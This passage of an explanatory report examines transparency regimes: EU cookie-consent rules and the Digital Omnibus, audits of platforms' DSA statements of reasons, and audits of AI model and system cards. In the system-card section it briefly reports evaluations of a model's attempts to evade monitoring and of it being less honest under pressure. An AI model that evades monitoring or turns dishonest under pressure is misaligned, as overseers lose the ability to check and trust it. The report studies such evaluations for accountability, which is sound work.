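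The chance of punishment is small. Many of the national data protection authorities that must enforce the rules have too few staff and interpret the law differently. Many consent platforms fall short of the framework's standard in its own audits. Singh and colleagues cite penalties of $170 million against Google and $68 million against Facebook, but a regulator cannot bring cases like those against a hundred thousand small websites.

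Privacy groups have tried to fill the gap with standardised complaints. The campaign group noyb filed one about the banner of the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, and the Belgian authority wanted to dismiss it because noyb had used a standard process to file it. According to CADE's *EU cookie compliance faces pressure as regulators tighten scrutiny and reform stalls*, the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national authorities, published a decision in July 2026 ordering the Belgian authority to examine the complaint on its merits. Privacy groups can now use mass complaints to press regulators to look at widespread non-compliance, though someone must still investigate each complaint.

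### Wanting tracking and accepting it

noyb, which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems chairs, puts the share of people who want tracking at 3–10%, depending on the study, and the consent rate that misleading banners achieve at up to 90%. If both figures are right, most recorded consent is false.

Consent rates do reach noyb's higher figure. In four experiments that Nouwens and colleagues compiled, 77% to about 98% of people accepted when the first screen had no reject button, and 55% to 83% still accepted when it had one. Acceptance was similar with Farronato and colleagues' neutral banner. Bad design therefore explains only part of the gap between noyb's two figures.

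The rest depends on what "want" means. Few people would say in a survey that they want advertisers to follow them, but many will accept tracking to get to an article because they don't mind much, expect refusal to break the page, or want the box to go away. Some of those reasons are compatible with valid consent, but a person who accepts because they expect the page to break has misunderstood the choice. Click logs don't show which reason a person had. Both sides also have reasons to prefer their own number, since noyb campaigns against tracking and the industry's revenue depends on the clicks.

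### Earlier attempts to let the browser answer

If people resent answering the same question on every website, a browser could answer it for them. Engineers have attempted this since the 1990s.

The Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, became an official web standard in 2002. Websites described their privacy practices in a format that browsers could read and compare with the user's settings. A short version used three- and four-letter codes to describe, for example, why the site collected data and who received it. Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, blocked many third-party cookies that lacked acceptable codes.

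*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) collected P3P codes, which describe a site's privacy practices to browsers, from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third, including 21 of the 100 most visited. It looked only for invalid, missing or contradictory codes, so it did not detect valid codes that misstated a site's practices. Some errors were typing mistakes, but thousands of websites had published the same invalid code, which technical support pages recommended as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies. The code worked, and the browser's default settings allowed cookies from 98% of the sites with invalid codes. Google later replaced the codes with an English sentence stating that it was not a P3P policy, and Internet Explorer accepted that too.

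A website could comply with P3P's format without giving the browser any information about its practices. The browser did not reject nonsense codes, and regulators did not use the codes to bring cases. Websites risked having their cookies blocked if they described their practices honestly, but kept them if they sent nonsense.

With Do Not Track, the browser sent every website an instruction not to track its user, instead of reading the website's description. By 2012 the main browsers offered the setting, but no law required websites to obey it, and companies could not agree on what counted as tracking. When Microsoft turned the signal on by default, advertisers argued that they could ignore it because a default was not the user's choice. The standards group closed in 2019 without finishing a standard. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year because trackers could use the signal to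 help recognise a device.

Global Privacy Control sends a similar signal, but California, Colorado, Connecticut and several other American states recognise it as a legal request to opt out. In *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU?*, the computer scientist Zimmeck, who founded the project, counts at least 385,000 websites that implement it. From 2027 California will also require browsers to offer the setting.

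American privacy laws generally let companies share a person's data until that person objects, so a signal such as Global Privacy Control only has to communicate an objection. EU law treats silence as a refusal, so a signal that repeats the refusal is useful mainly if it stops websites from asking for consent. Zimmeck wants EU authorities to treat Global Privacy Control as a refusal or withdrawal of consent, and to forbid banners for the purposes it covers. He concedes that the signal cannot express consent, but argues that a different mechanism could do so, or that the signal's designers could add this feature.

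### Article 88b

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a European version of such a signal as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a plan to simplify EU digital law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains that the plan consists of two bills. One changed the AI Act and has been in force since July 2026. The other, on data and privacy, contains the cookie proposals and is still going through the legislature.

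The data bill would have moved most of the cookie rules into the GDPR through two new articles. Article 88a listed low-risk purposes that would no longer need consent, such as a website counting its own visitors. It let people refuse with a single click and barred the website from asking again for six months. The Commission estimated that half of private websites and 80% of public ones would not need a banner, though Bruegel notes that these shares include websites that already do not need one.

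Article 88b would have required websites to let people consent, refuse and object "through automated and machine-readable means", and to respect their choices. Browser makers, except small and medium-sized ones, would have had to build a setting for this. Websites would have had 24 months to prepare and browser makers 48. Media companies would not have had to respect the signals, because the Commission wanted to protect the advertising income that pays for journalism.

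Schöttle and Calabro, two lawyers at Osborne Clarke, doubted that a browser setting for consent would end pop-ups. A website must still give visitors information before it processes their data, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. They expected many websites to meet both duties with a notice on the page, even for visitors whose browser had already signalled their choice. Bruegel warned that many browser makers profit from personal data and could hide the setting in a confusing menu, as websites have done with the reject button.

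Google and the advertising industry lobbied against the article, mainly because of its cost. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* describes a study that Implement Consulting Group produced for Google in March 2026. Implement used the results of Apple's tracking prompt for iPhone apps to predict that consent rates would fall by at least 60–65%. It estimated that European advertisers would then lose €40–50 billion a year in revenue, because ads chosen without personal data sell less and are harder to measure. Alliance Digitale, which represents the French digital advertising industry, urged lawmakers to delete Article 88b and the limits on repeated requests in Article 88a.

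noyb replied that the forecast treats the signal as a switch that turns off all advertising. The Commission's text let people consent website by website, so a reader could refuse tracking by Google but allow it for a favourite newspaper. And media companies were exempt anyway.

Zimmeck adds that targeted advertisements raise publishers' revenue by only about 4% over generic ones. This does not refute the Google-funded study, which estimated advertisers' earnings from sales, not publishers' earnings from advertising space. His observation that American states saw no disruption offers European publishers little reassurance, since the American signal affects only people who choose to turn it on. The opposing estimate of €40–50 billion assumes that people's responses to an app prompt predict how they would use a browser setting with exceptions for particular websites.

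noyb's two main points are also in some tension. The more easily a website can ask a visitor for an exception, the less advertising income falls and the more pop-ups remain. The details of that mechanism would largely have decided who was right, and the proposal left them to future technical standards.

The member states' governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, sided with the industry and removed Article 88b entirely in their compromise text of 18 June 2026. Germany, France and Poland had asked for this, according to noyb. PPC Land reports that the text kept the single-click refusal and the six-month limit. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reported that nineteen digital rights groups published an open letter in September urging lawmakers to keep the signal. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) had already written to governments in support of the signal.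 EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, accepted the aim but wanted the rules to stay in ePrivacy law, with stricter conditions to prevent signals from becoming a new way to track people.

The Council settled its formal position on 21 October 2026, still without the signal. The position keeps the cookie rule in the ePrivacy Directive, with a longer list of exceptions. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) says these include anonymous visitor statistics for a website's own use, device security, and measuring advertisements that depend only on the page's content. Tracking across websites would still need consent. People could refuse with one click, and the website could not ask again for four months, down from the Commission's six.

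Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, but not to keep the signal. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany had also opposed the signal and thought three months without a new request was long enough.

As of December 2026, none of this is law. The European Parliament could still restore Article 88b and expects to agree its position in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described its political groups as still far apart in October. Parliament, Council and Commission must then negotiate a common text. The Council's version would give member states two years after that to write the new cookie rules into national law, so visitors would probably not see fewer banners before 2029.

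## Audits of platforms' statements of reasons

Platforms' statements of reasons are easier to collect for an audit than consent banners, which auditors have to find by visiting websites one by one. Platforms send copies of the statements to a single public database run by the European Commission. Article 17 of the DSA requires every hosting service, from cloud storage companies to social networks, to give users these statements. Article 24(5) requires copies only from online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, began submitting copies in September 2023, and the others had to start in February 2024.

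### From a removed video to the database

Suppose a platform's software detects and removes a video that seems to break the rules, without anyone watching it. The platform sends the user a statement of reasons, then removes any personal data from the statement and puts the rest into the European Commission's standard form. According to the Commission, platforms can submit statements through a web form or directly from their own computers, up to 100 at a time.

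The database automatically rejects a statement with an empty required field or a value that is not on the list of allowed ones, such as "maybe" in the field for automated decisions. An accepted statement gets its own web address, and from the next day anybody can search for it or download it with that day's other statements. After six months it disappears from the search page. After 18 months the Commission moves the daily files to an internal archive and keeps only totals public.

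The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the fields, which the Commission revised in July 2025. These are the main ones:

| What the platform records | Status |
|---|---|
| The restriction: on visibility, payments, the service or the account | At least one required |
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | Required, free text |
| The ground: illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms | Required |
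| The law or clause, and why the content falls under it | Required, free text |
| The category of violation, from a fixed list | Required |
| The type of content, such as text, video or product | Required |
| The dates of the content and of the restriction | Required |
| The countries where the restriction applies | Required |
| What prompted the decision, such as a user's complaint | Required |
| Whether software detected the content, and whether it made the decision | Required |
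| The content's language, more specific keywords, a link to the rule, and whether content that broke the terms was also illegal | Optional |

The record shows that the platform removed the video as hate speech but does not include the video itself, so nobody can use the database alone to check whether the decision was right. The Commission also leaves out the user's options for redress, because they concern only the user.

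Some removals never reach the database because, as Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) point out in *Trading nuance for scale?*, platforms owe no statement when a court or public authority orders them to take content down. The database's country field accepts only members of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so a reader cannot tell whether the platform also removed the content elsewhere. ITIF, an American think tank, objects to gaps of this kind in *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) and warns that other countries will have little insight into the law's effect on speech outside Europe.

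### The number of statements

In early September 2026 the European Commission counted 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, up from 3,714,634,412 ten days earlier. The September count averages about 21 million statements a day, or 245 a second. One person reading nonstop, at ten seconds a statement, would need about 1,200 years to read them all. Platforms have no choice about the volume because the law requires a statement for every restriction, unlike banks, which file too many reports out of caution.

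Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed 131 million statements of reasons that the largest platforms submitted to the DSA Transparency Database over ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping submitted 52.2% of them, TikTok 17.1% and Amazon 10.8%. Totals for the whole database therefore mostly describe product listings rather than speech, and most later audits cover only the eight largest social networks.

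### Generic reasons

Kaushal and colleagues found that the Commission's form covered everything in Article 17 except redress. But it left platforms a lot of discretion, because only eight of its 33 fields were compulsory in all cases. Platforms cited their own terms as the ground in 99.8% of statements and a law in 0.2%.

That figure alone does not show that platforms were evading the duty. Their terms usually forbid what the law forbids, and it is easier to apply one set of terms everywhere than to check the laws of 27 countries. Papaevangelou and Votta examined 439 million statements from the eight social networks, from September 2023 to January 2024, and found that platforms applied 99% of restrictions uniformly across the EU or the European Economic Area. But the Commission wanted the database to help monitor the spread of illegal content, and the database is of little use for that if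 platforms report nearly everything as a breach of terms.

The category of violation is recorded separately from whether the platform cites its terms, although *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) conflates the two. Platforms that cite their terms can still choose a precise category, such as self-harm or scams, but they often choose a catch-all. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.58 billion statements from the same eight networks between March and October 2024. It found that the average network used the vaguest category, then called "scope of platform service", for 41.04% of its statements. In the database's first 100 days, the figure was 42.68%.

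*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023), an earlier audit of those 100 days, covered 353 million statements and found that platforms filled in the compulsory fields but often left the optional ones blank. Shahi and colleagues saw no improvement a year later. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any optional fields.

Shahi and colleagues examined whether the networks had moderated differently around the European Parliament election of June 2024. They looked for sudden spikes in each network's moderation activity and compared the statements from those spikes with statements from ordinary days. On 10 May TikTok suspended accounts en masse for operating outside the scope of its service, but the statements did not show whether this was related to the election. The researchers could connect a September spike at LinkedIn with the election because LinkedIn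 had labelled the old comments it acted on as election-related misinformation.

A larger sample does not help much, because the same information is missing from every record. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, analysed 3.52 billion statements from 20 months, nearly 27 times as many as Kaushal and colleagues used. They ran regressions to see whether the data could explain how severe a restriction was, when platforms classed content as illegal and how fast they acted. They concluded that the database fell short of all three of its aims: transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions and monitoring of illegal content. Part of the problem was the design of the form and the ways of accessing the data. They recommend reviewing the aims as well as the database.

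### X and its manual moderators

The pooled statements did show a contradiction that no single notice could have revealed. Shahi and colleagues found that the social network X marked nearly all of its 628,000 statements as "not automated" and reported that it had acted on the day the content appeared. A moderator may well see a single post within hours, but almost all of these statements concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are hard for people to spot by hand in large numbers.

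On other networks, faster moderation is associated with more automation. When TikTok restricted content only in France, for example, it relied more on people to detect the content, and Papaevangelou and Votta found a median delay of more than 30 days. X claimed that its moderation was both fast and entirely manual.

X's statements of reasons also conflicted with its periodic transparency reports, which the DSA requires too. The reports described automated tools, and Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci found that they counted over 2 million actions for a period in which X sent the database only 466,000 statements. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023), which analyzed 156 million statements from the first two months, had already found that TikTok reported about 350 times as many actions per user as X did.

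### After the EU harmonised the reports

Such comparisons became easier in July 2025, when the common templates for transparency reports took effect. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first of these reports, for the second half of 2025, with the 630 million statements that the eight networks sent to the database over the same months.

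The table shows how many times each network acted on its own initiative against content that broke its terms. The two columns should roughly match.

| Network | Database (millions) | Own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
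| X | none | 20.87 |

The counts for Facebook and Instagram match fairly well, but both could be wrong if they come from the same faulty internal record. Their accounts of automation do not match, since both networks reported extensive automated moderation but never marked a statement as fully automated. This may be partly a matter of definition, because the rules do not clearly distinguish "partially" from "fully" automated, and Trujillo and colleagues ask the Commission to clarify the terms.

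Differing definitions cannot explain the gap between X's database records and its transparency report. X sent the database about 220,000 statements, nearly all for synthetic media that it said it had removed by hand on the day of posting. Its transparency report listed almost 21 million actions against content that broke its terms, and gave an accuracy rate of about 99% for its automated moderation. X could reconcile the two only by saying that the database covered just its manual moderation, a small part of the total, but it would then have failed to send the statements that Article 24(5) requires for the other actions. X was also late. It sent almost nothing for the first 56 days and then took a median of 31 days to submit each statement, although the law forbids "undue delay". On a scale from 1 to 5, Trujillo and colleagues gave X's database records 1 and its transparency report 4.67,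 and they suspect that separate teams produce them.

Researchers could use the database despite its poor statements because platforms had to describe the same conduct twice. Papaevangelou and Votta defend the database partly on these grounds. They accept that the data are unreliable and lack context, but argue that outsiders can observe moderation in a way they could not before, and that the Commission may be able to use the discrepancies in the proceedings it opened against X in December 2023.

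So far, public reporting of these problems has not led to better data. Researchers first reported X's contradictions in 2023, and X was still submitting the same kind of statement at the end of 2025. However, national regulators have begun to investigate compliance with Article 17 itself. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur opened proceedings against the marketplace eBay in January 2026, and its preliminary findings include infringements of the rules on statements of reasons.

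### Whether the form is to blame

Some errors get through because the database checks only the format of statements. It does not require the restriction to come after the post, which may be why it accepted about 12,000 TikTok statements that dated the restriction before the post. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) found a statement with the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for facts. In another, the platform admitted that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of its decision so that the form would upload.

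Ranucci and colleagues argue that the form also encourages vague answers. Its categories mostly describe harms, but platforms enforce many rules that are not about harm, such as who may open a seller's account. The most general category, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", also overlaps with the specific ones. Its official keywords include nudity and age restrictions, and every breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so a platform worried about choosing the wrong category can always correctly choose this one.

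Researchers had GPT-4.1 sort the written rules of 31 large services into the Commission's categories. The model did not face fines, but it also chose the general category most often, 21.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the form itself leads platforms to use that category, because when one of the researchers sorted a sample by hand, only about 30% of the model's choices agreed with hers. The overlap in the official keywords is more convincing, since anyone can see it by reading the form. But it does not explain why platforms leave the optional fields blank or why X's two accounts disagree.

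### What the user learns

Brandes examined one statement from each of 25 platforms. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading the number was 24. The best statement told the developer of a browser extension which two permissions the extension requested but did not use. The sample is small, 23 of the statements came from the same day, and a language model did the coding, though Brandes checked it. But Groesch and colleagues reached a similar result on far more data. According to Ranucci and colleagues, that study found that nearly half of the platforms analysed gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category.

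Users have an advantage over researchers because they know what they posted. One platform rejected a photograph for a "Photo Quality Issue", a reason that is of little use to a researcher but may be enough for a user who can see that the photograph is blurred. The user's notice must also explain how to appeal. None of these audits examined the notices that users received, and a platform could give users more detail than it submits to the database. However, the public copy is supposed to give the same facts and grounds, so if it is generic, the notice probably is too.

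To appeal effectively, a user needs to know what the platform thinks is wrong. Suppose a marketplace removes a listing for a kitchen knife. If the notice only mentions "prohibited products", the seller can do little more than ask for another review. If it explains that software classified the knife as a combat weapon, she can send the manufacturer's description. Asking for another review can still help, because the DSA requires platforms to involve people in handling complaints, but an appeal that cannot address the reason gives the reviewer no new information.

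Researchers have tried using software to match a statement to the relevant clause in the platform's terms. Ranucci and colleagues describe a study by Eßer and Spanakis (2025) that did this for TikTok and checked 100 statements by hand. The study found that the clauses were often as broad as the statements, so a user who learned which clause applied might still not know what was wrong with the video.

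## Audits of model cards and system cards

Platforms fill in a form that the European Commission designed, but AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to write about their models. Their documentation ranges from an empty page to more than 300 pages.

### What the cards were meant to do

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, then a researcher at Google, and several colleagues proposed that every released model have a model card. The card was supposed to warn against unsuitable uses and report test results separately for different groups of people. A face recognition system that is right 95% of the time overall may be wrong far more often for dark-skinned women, which the average would hide.

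Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed a similar document for datasets a year earlier, called a datasheet after the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. It would explain what the data contain and why and how they were collected. Both documents were mainly for other developers, who would otherwise have to guess whether a model or dataset suited their purpose.

### Empty sections on Hugging Face

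Hugging Face displays each model's card on the model's main page and suggests headings for it. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, collected data on the 74,970 models that the site hosted in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used a program to search the cards for words that mark each section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

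| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they made a model far more often than how well it worked or where it failed. Only 27% of the evaluation sections they filled in, or about 4% of all cards, contained sentences reporting test results. A program identified these results by classifying sentences, so it may have missed results given only in tables. Most of the results it found were averages over a whole test, with no breakdown by group.

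Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". These disclaimers protect the developer, but they apply to almost any model, so they hardly help a reader choose between models.

About 85% of the environmental sections came from tools that train a model and write part of its card automatically. This automation is useful because it records information about the specific model that its developer might not have bothered to write down.

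*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined the documentation of 24,065 datasets in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card file, but 6,578 of the files were empty. Among the 7,433 non-empty cards, 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets were complete, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets with no downloads.

A card counted as "complete" if it had some text under each of the five headings that Hugging Face suggests, which is a low standard. One of those headings covers social impact, bias and other limitations, and that section made up 2.1% of the words in the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets.

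Both audits relied on programs that look for headings and keywords, which cannot measure the quality of a section. For *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (2024), Pepe, Nardone and colleagues instead read the cards of 389 heavily downloaded models, with two people assessing each card. They found some information about the training data in 58% of the cards and a description of possible bias in 18%.

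Good model cards give specific warnings that the others lack. For example, the card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative warns that it rates "This film was filmed in France" as positive with a probability of 0.89, but that the probability falls to 0.08 when the country is Afghanistan. A developer planning to sort film reviews with this model would learn that it may mark down films because of where they were shot.

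### More cards, written by templates

By 2025 the share of models with a card had risen. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg's *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found cards for 67% of them. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) similarly reports that over 31% of models had no card in March 2025.

The median card had 238 words. The shortest had 11 characters, and the longest had about 2.8 million words, which would take nearly 190 hours to read.

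Many models on the site are adaptations of other models. Laufer and colleagues found that the card of an original model is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30% of the derived models had cards labeled as automatically generated. Adapting a model for medical questions, for example, probably changes how it behaves, so the original card no longer fully describes it, and a card generated from a template will not record what changed.

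Counts of missing cards can overstate the problem. Suryani, Karmakar and colleagues found in *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face to Foster Multidisciplinary AI Research* that almost half of the models on Hugging Face had no downloads, and a missing card misleads nobody if the model is an abandoned experiment. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had a card, but that the quality and structure of those cards were highly uneven.

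*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, its test scores and the computing power it needs. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far anyone can explain the model's outputs. *Learning From the Best* (2026) looked closely at 18 cards for popular models. Seventeen contained sample code for running the model, and 12 discussed its intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. Developers evidently write for colleagues who want to get a model running quickly, and the cards serve those readers fairly well.

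Machine-readable documentation has the same gaps. An AI bill of materials is a structured inventory of what went into a model, which a company's software could check automatically before anyone installs the model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that the inventories generated for Hugging Face models usually had basic fields and a description, but largely lacked meaningful descriptions and governance information. A program that checks only whether fields are filled would accept these inventories.

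### A test of adding cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card affects a model's downloads. They chose 42 models with no card, or one of at most 100 words, from the 5,000 most downloaded. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote new cards of roughly 600 words, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after with those of 92 similar models that they left alone.

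Downloads of the second batch rose by 29%, while those of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in its comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid the effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak, because the holiday fell within the three weeks after both uploads and affected the comparison models too. The positive result therefore comes from 16 models, and the 95% confidence interval for their increase is about 11% to 47%.

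A larger and more consistent increase in downloads would still not show that the cards informed anyone. A card adds text that search engines can find, so more people may have come across the model. A detailed page can also make a model look trustworthy to people who don't read the page, much as the existence of a privacy policy reassures people. Some downloads also come from programs that fetch a model automatically.

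An informative card could even reduce downloads by helping people rule out unsuitable models. If a card explains that a speech recognition model makes many mistakes with Scottish accents, a call centre in Glasgow should choose a different one. A better experiment would give developers a task and several models, show the cards to half of the developers, and compare how often each group picks the most suitable model.

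### What writers and readers of cards report

For *User Studies*, part of its 2022 guidebook, Hugging Face asked eight people in different jobs, including two engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant, to rank the sections of a model card and comment on three designs. Readers ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second among those they look at first, but writers found it one of the hardest to write, so it is often missing.

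The study's eight participants found an ordinary text card concise and readable. Most found an interactive design overwhelming, and several also found a semi-interactive one overwhelming, though generally less so. Eight people are too few to show how common these views are, but their ranking is consistent with the audits. So is the study's remark that engineers who write documentation tend to stress only certain kinds of information.

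Difficulty probably matters more than time. A card takes 40 minutes to write when the writer already has the information. Writing honestly about bias requires testing for it first, which can take days, and the results may discourage people from using the model.

Hugging Face responded by offering default text for the limitations section, chosen by type of model, and reports that this increased the number of cards. Such text can only describe what is generally true of that type, so it fills the section that auditors check but tells readers little they couldn't have learned elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that people's opinion of a dataset card depends strongly on how comprehensive it is, so generic text may also improve a card's reputation without making it more useful.

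### Scores for leading companies

Large AI companies have staff to write documentation, but they also have information they want to keep secret. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, scores them on 100 items, including the size of the training data, the energy used in training, the risks they tested for and whether they protect whistleblowers. Foundation models are roughly what the AI Act calls general-purpose models.

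| Edition | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the progress of 2024 has reversed. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

The fall in the average exaggerates the change. The researchers revised the items in 2025 and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), raised the bar for several of them so that companies would earn points only for useful information. They also scored four companies for the first time, and these averaged about 22. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so roughly half of the fall comes from adding companies that disclose little. (The 2024 average also includes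 five companies that the researchers did not score again.)

Some companies became more secretive. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The researchers also ask companies to submit reports, and the share that agreed fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect a refusal to take part.

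The 2024 edition shows that an intermediary can obtain new disclosures while companies cooperate. On average, each company published information on about 17 items it had not previously made public, although no law required it. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but see little reason to aim for a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle.

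Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best, with IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs taking the top three places. Wan and colleagues do not test why. A plausible reason is that a bank can ask about training data before it signs a contract, while someone who downloads a chatbot app cannot. The index includes only four business-focused companies, so IBM's unusual openness may also explain much of the difference.

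### Late, missing and enormous cards

Sometimes the card appears after people have started using the model, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

Documentation also goes out of date as companies update their models. A study of seven models by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, called this "documentation drift" (reported in Tech Brew, 2025). David Robusto, who wrote the study, said that documenting every update takes a lot of time and that companies may worry about what rivals could learn from the documentation.

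Other cards have grown much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) reports six pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages. The next card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is shorter, at a little over 200 pages, but would still take more than four hours to read.

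Much of this length has a purpose. The September card covers help with weapons, hacking, child safety, political bias, attempts to evade monitoring and the model's own welfare, with the method and results for each. Its four-page summary, which can be read in ten minutes, includes two unflattering findings. The model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as low, up from very low.

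But a long card can still omit things. The same card describes the sources of its training data in one paragraph, as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The paragraph also explains how Anthropic's web crawler behaves. Wan and colleagues found that training data is among the subjects companies are most opaque about, and the compulsory training-data summaries are supposed to fill this gap.

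### Whether outsiders can check the tests

Most of a system card consists of test results, which readers often cannot interpret without further details. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in a test. If its developer allows ten independent attempts per problem and counts any success, the model will solve about 89% of the problems. Two companies could therefore report scores of 20% and 89% for identical models, and readers would think the models differed greatly unless both cards stated the number of attempts.

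Anthropic's September card says that its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards. These comparisons are only as reliable as the details each company provides. The companies may also have trained on the test questions (known as contamination), which raises scores without raising ability. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

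The differences are largest for tests of dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a comparison called *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It found that the card for Claude Opus 4 described more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risk in great detail. It rated Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed, and found no such evaluation from the Chinese company DeepSeek for its R1 model.

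Detailed accounts are not necessarily verifiable. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded that the 319-page card makes the results sound easier to verify than they are and understates how serious some declines in safety were. Anthropic had also stopped disclosing certain details about contamination. The review found similar problems in cards from OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than they did about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors'.

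STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, could help with some of this. It lists what a model report should disclose about each dangerous-capability test so that outsiders can judge how rigorous the test was. It starts with chemical and biological tests and includes a three-page template. The template makes omissions easier to see, but it cannot make every test repeatable, because publishing the questions from a biological weapons test might help people who want to build such weapons and would let developers train their models on the questions. For such tests, the public has to rely on regulators or outside evaluators who can see the confidential material.

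### Readers of empty cards and long ones

An empty card is mostly a problem for developers who choose a model for others to use and, through them, for the people the model affects. A hospital technician who finds no limitations section cannot tell whether the model's developer found no problems or never looked. This is hardest on small organisations, which cannot afford to run their own tests.

A card of several hundred pages serves safety researchers and rival laboratories well, but a company that wants to build a customer service assistant has a few narrow questions and must work out which of fifty or more subsections address them. New cards also come out before readers have finished the old ones. Anthropic published at least seven long cards between April and November 2026, including the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July, between the June and September cards.

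Even enthusiasts such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each card for a large audience, have started to skim. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* he wrote that with a 319-page card you eventually have to "skip over various things". In November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he explained that he now concentrates on what is new. That is a sensible way to use limited time, and his readers learn far more than they would on their own, but a weakness that stays the same from one card to the next may stop getting attention.

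Software can help people find information in long documents. Wan and colleagues used AI agents to search for information about six of the companies they scored. The agents found useful material, though people still had to review every item. A customer could similarly ask a chatbot to find the three relevant pages in a system card and then check those pages. It is harder for software to fix empty cards. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) explores having a language model write the card, and a good tool could summarise the code and any accompanying paper. But it couldn't report how well a speech recognition model handles Scottish accents if nobody had tested that.

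## Audits of training-data summaries required by law

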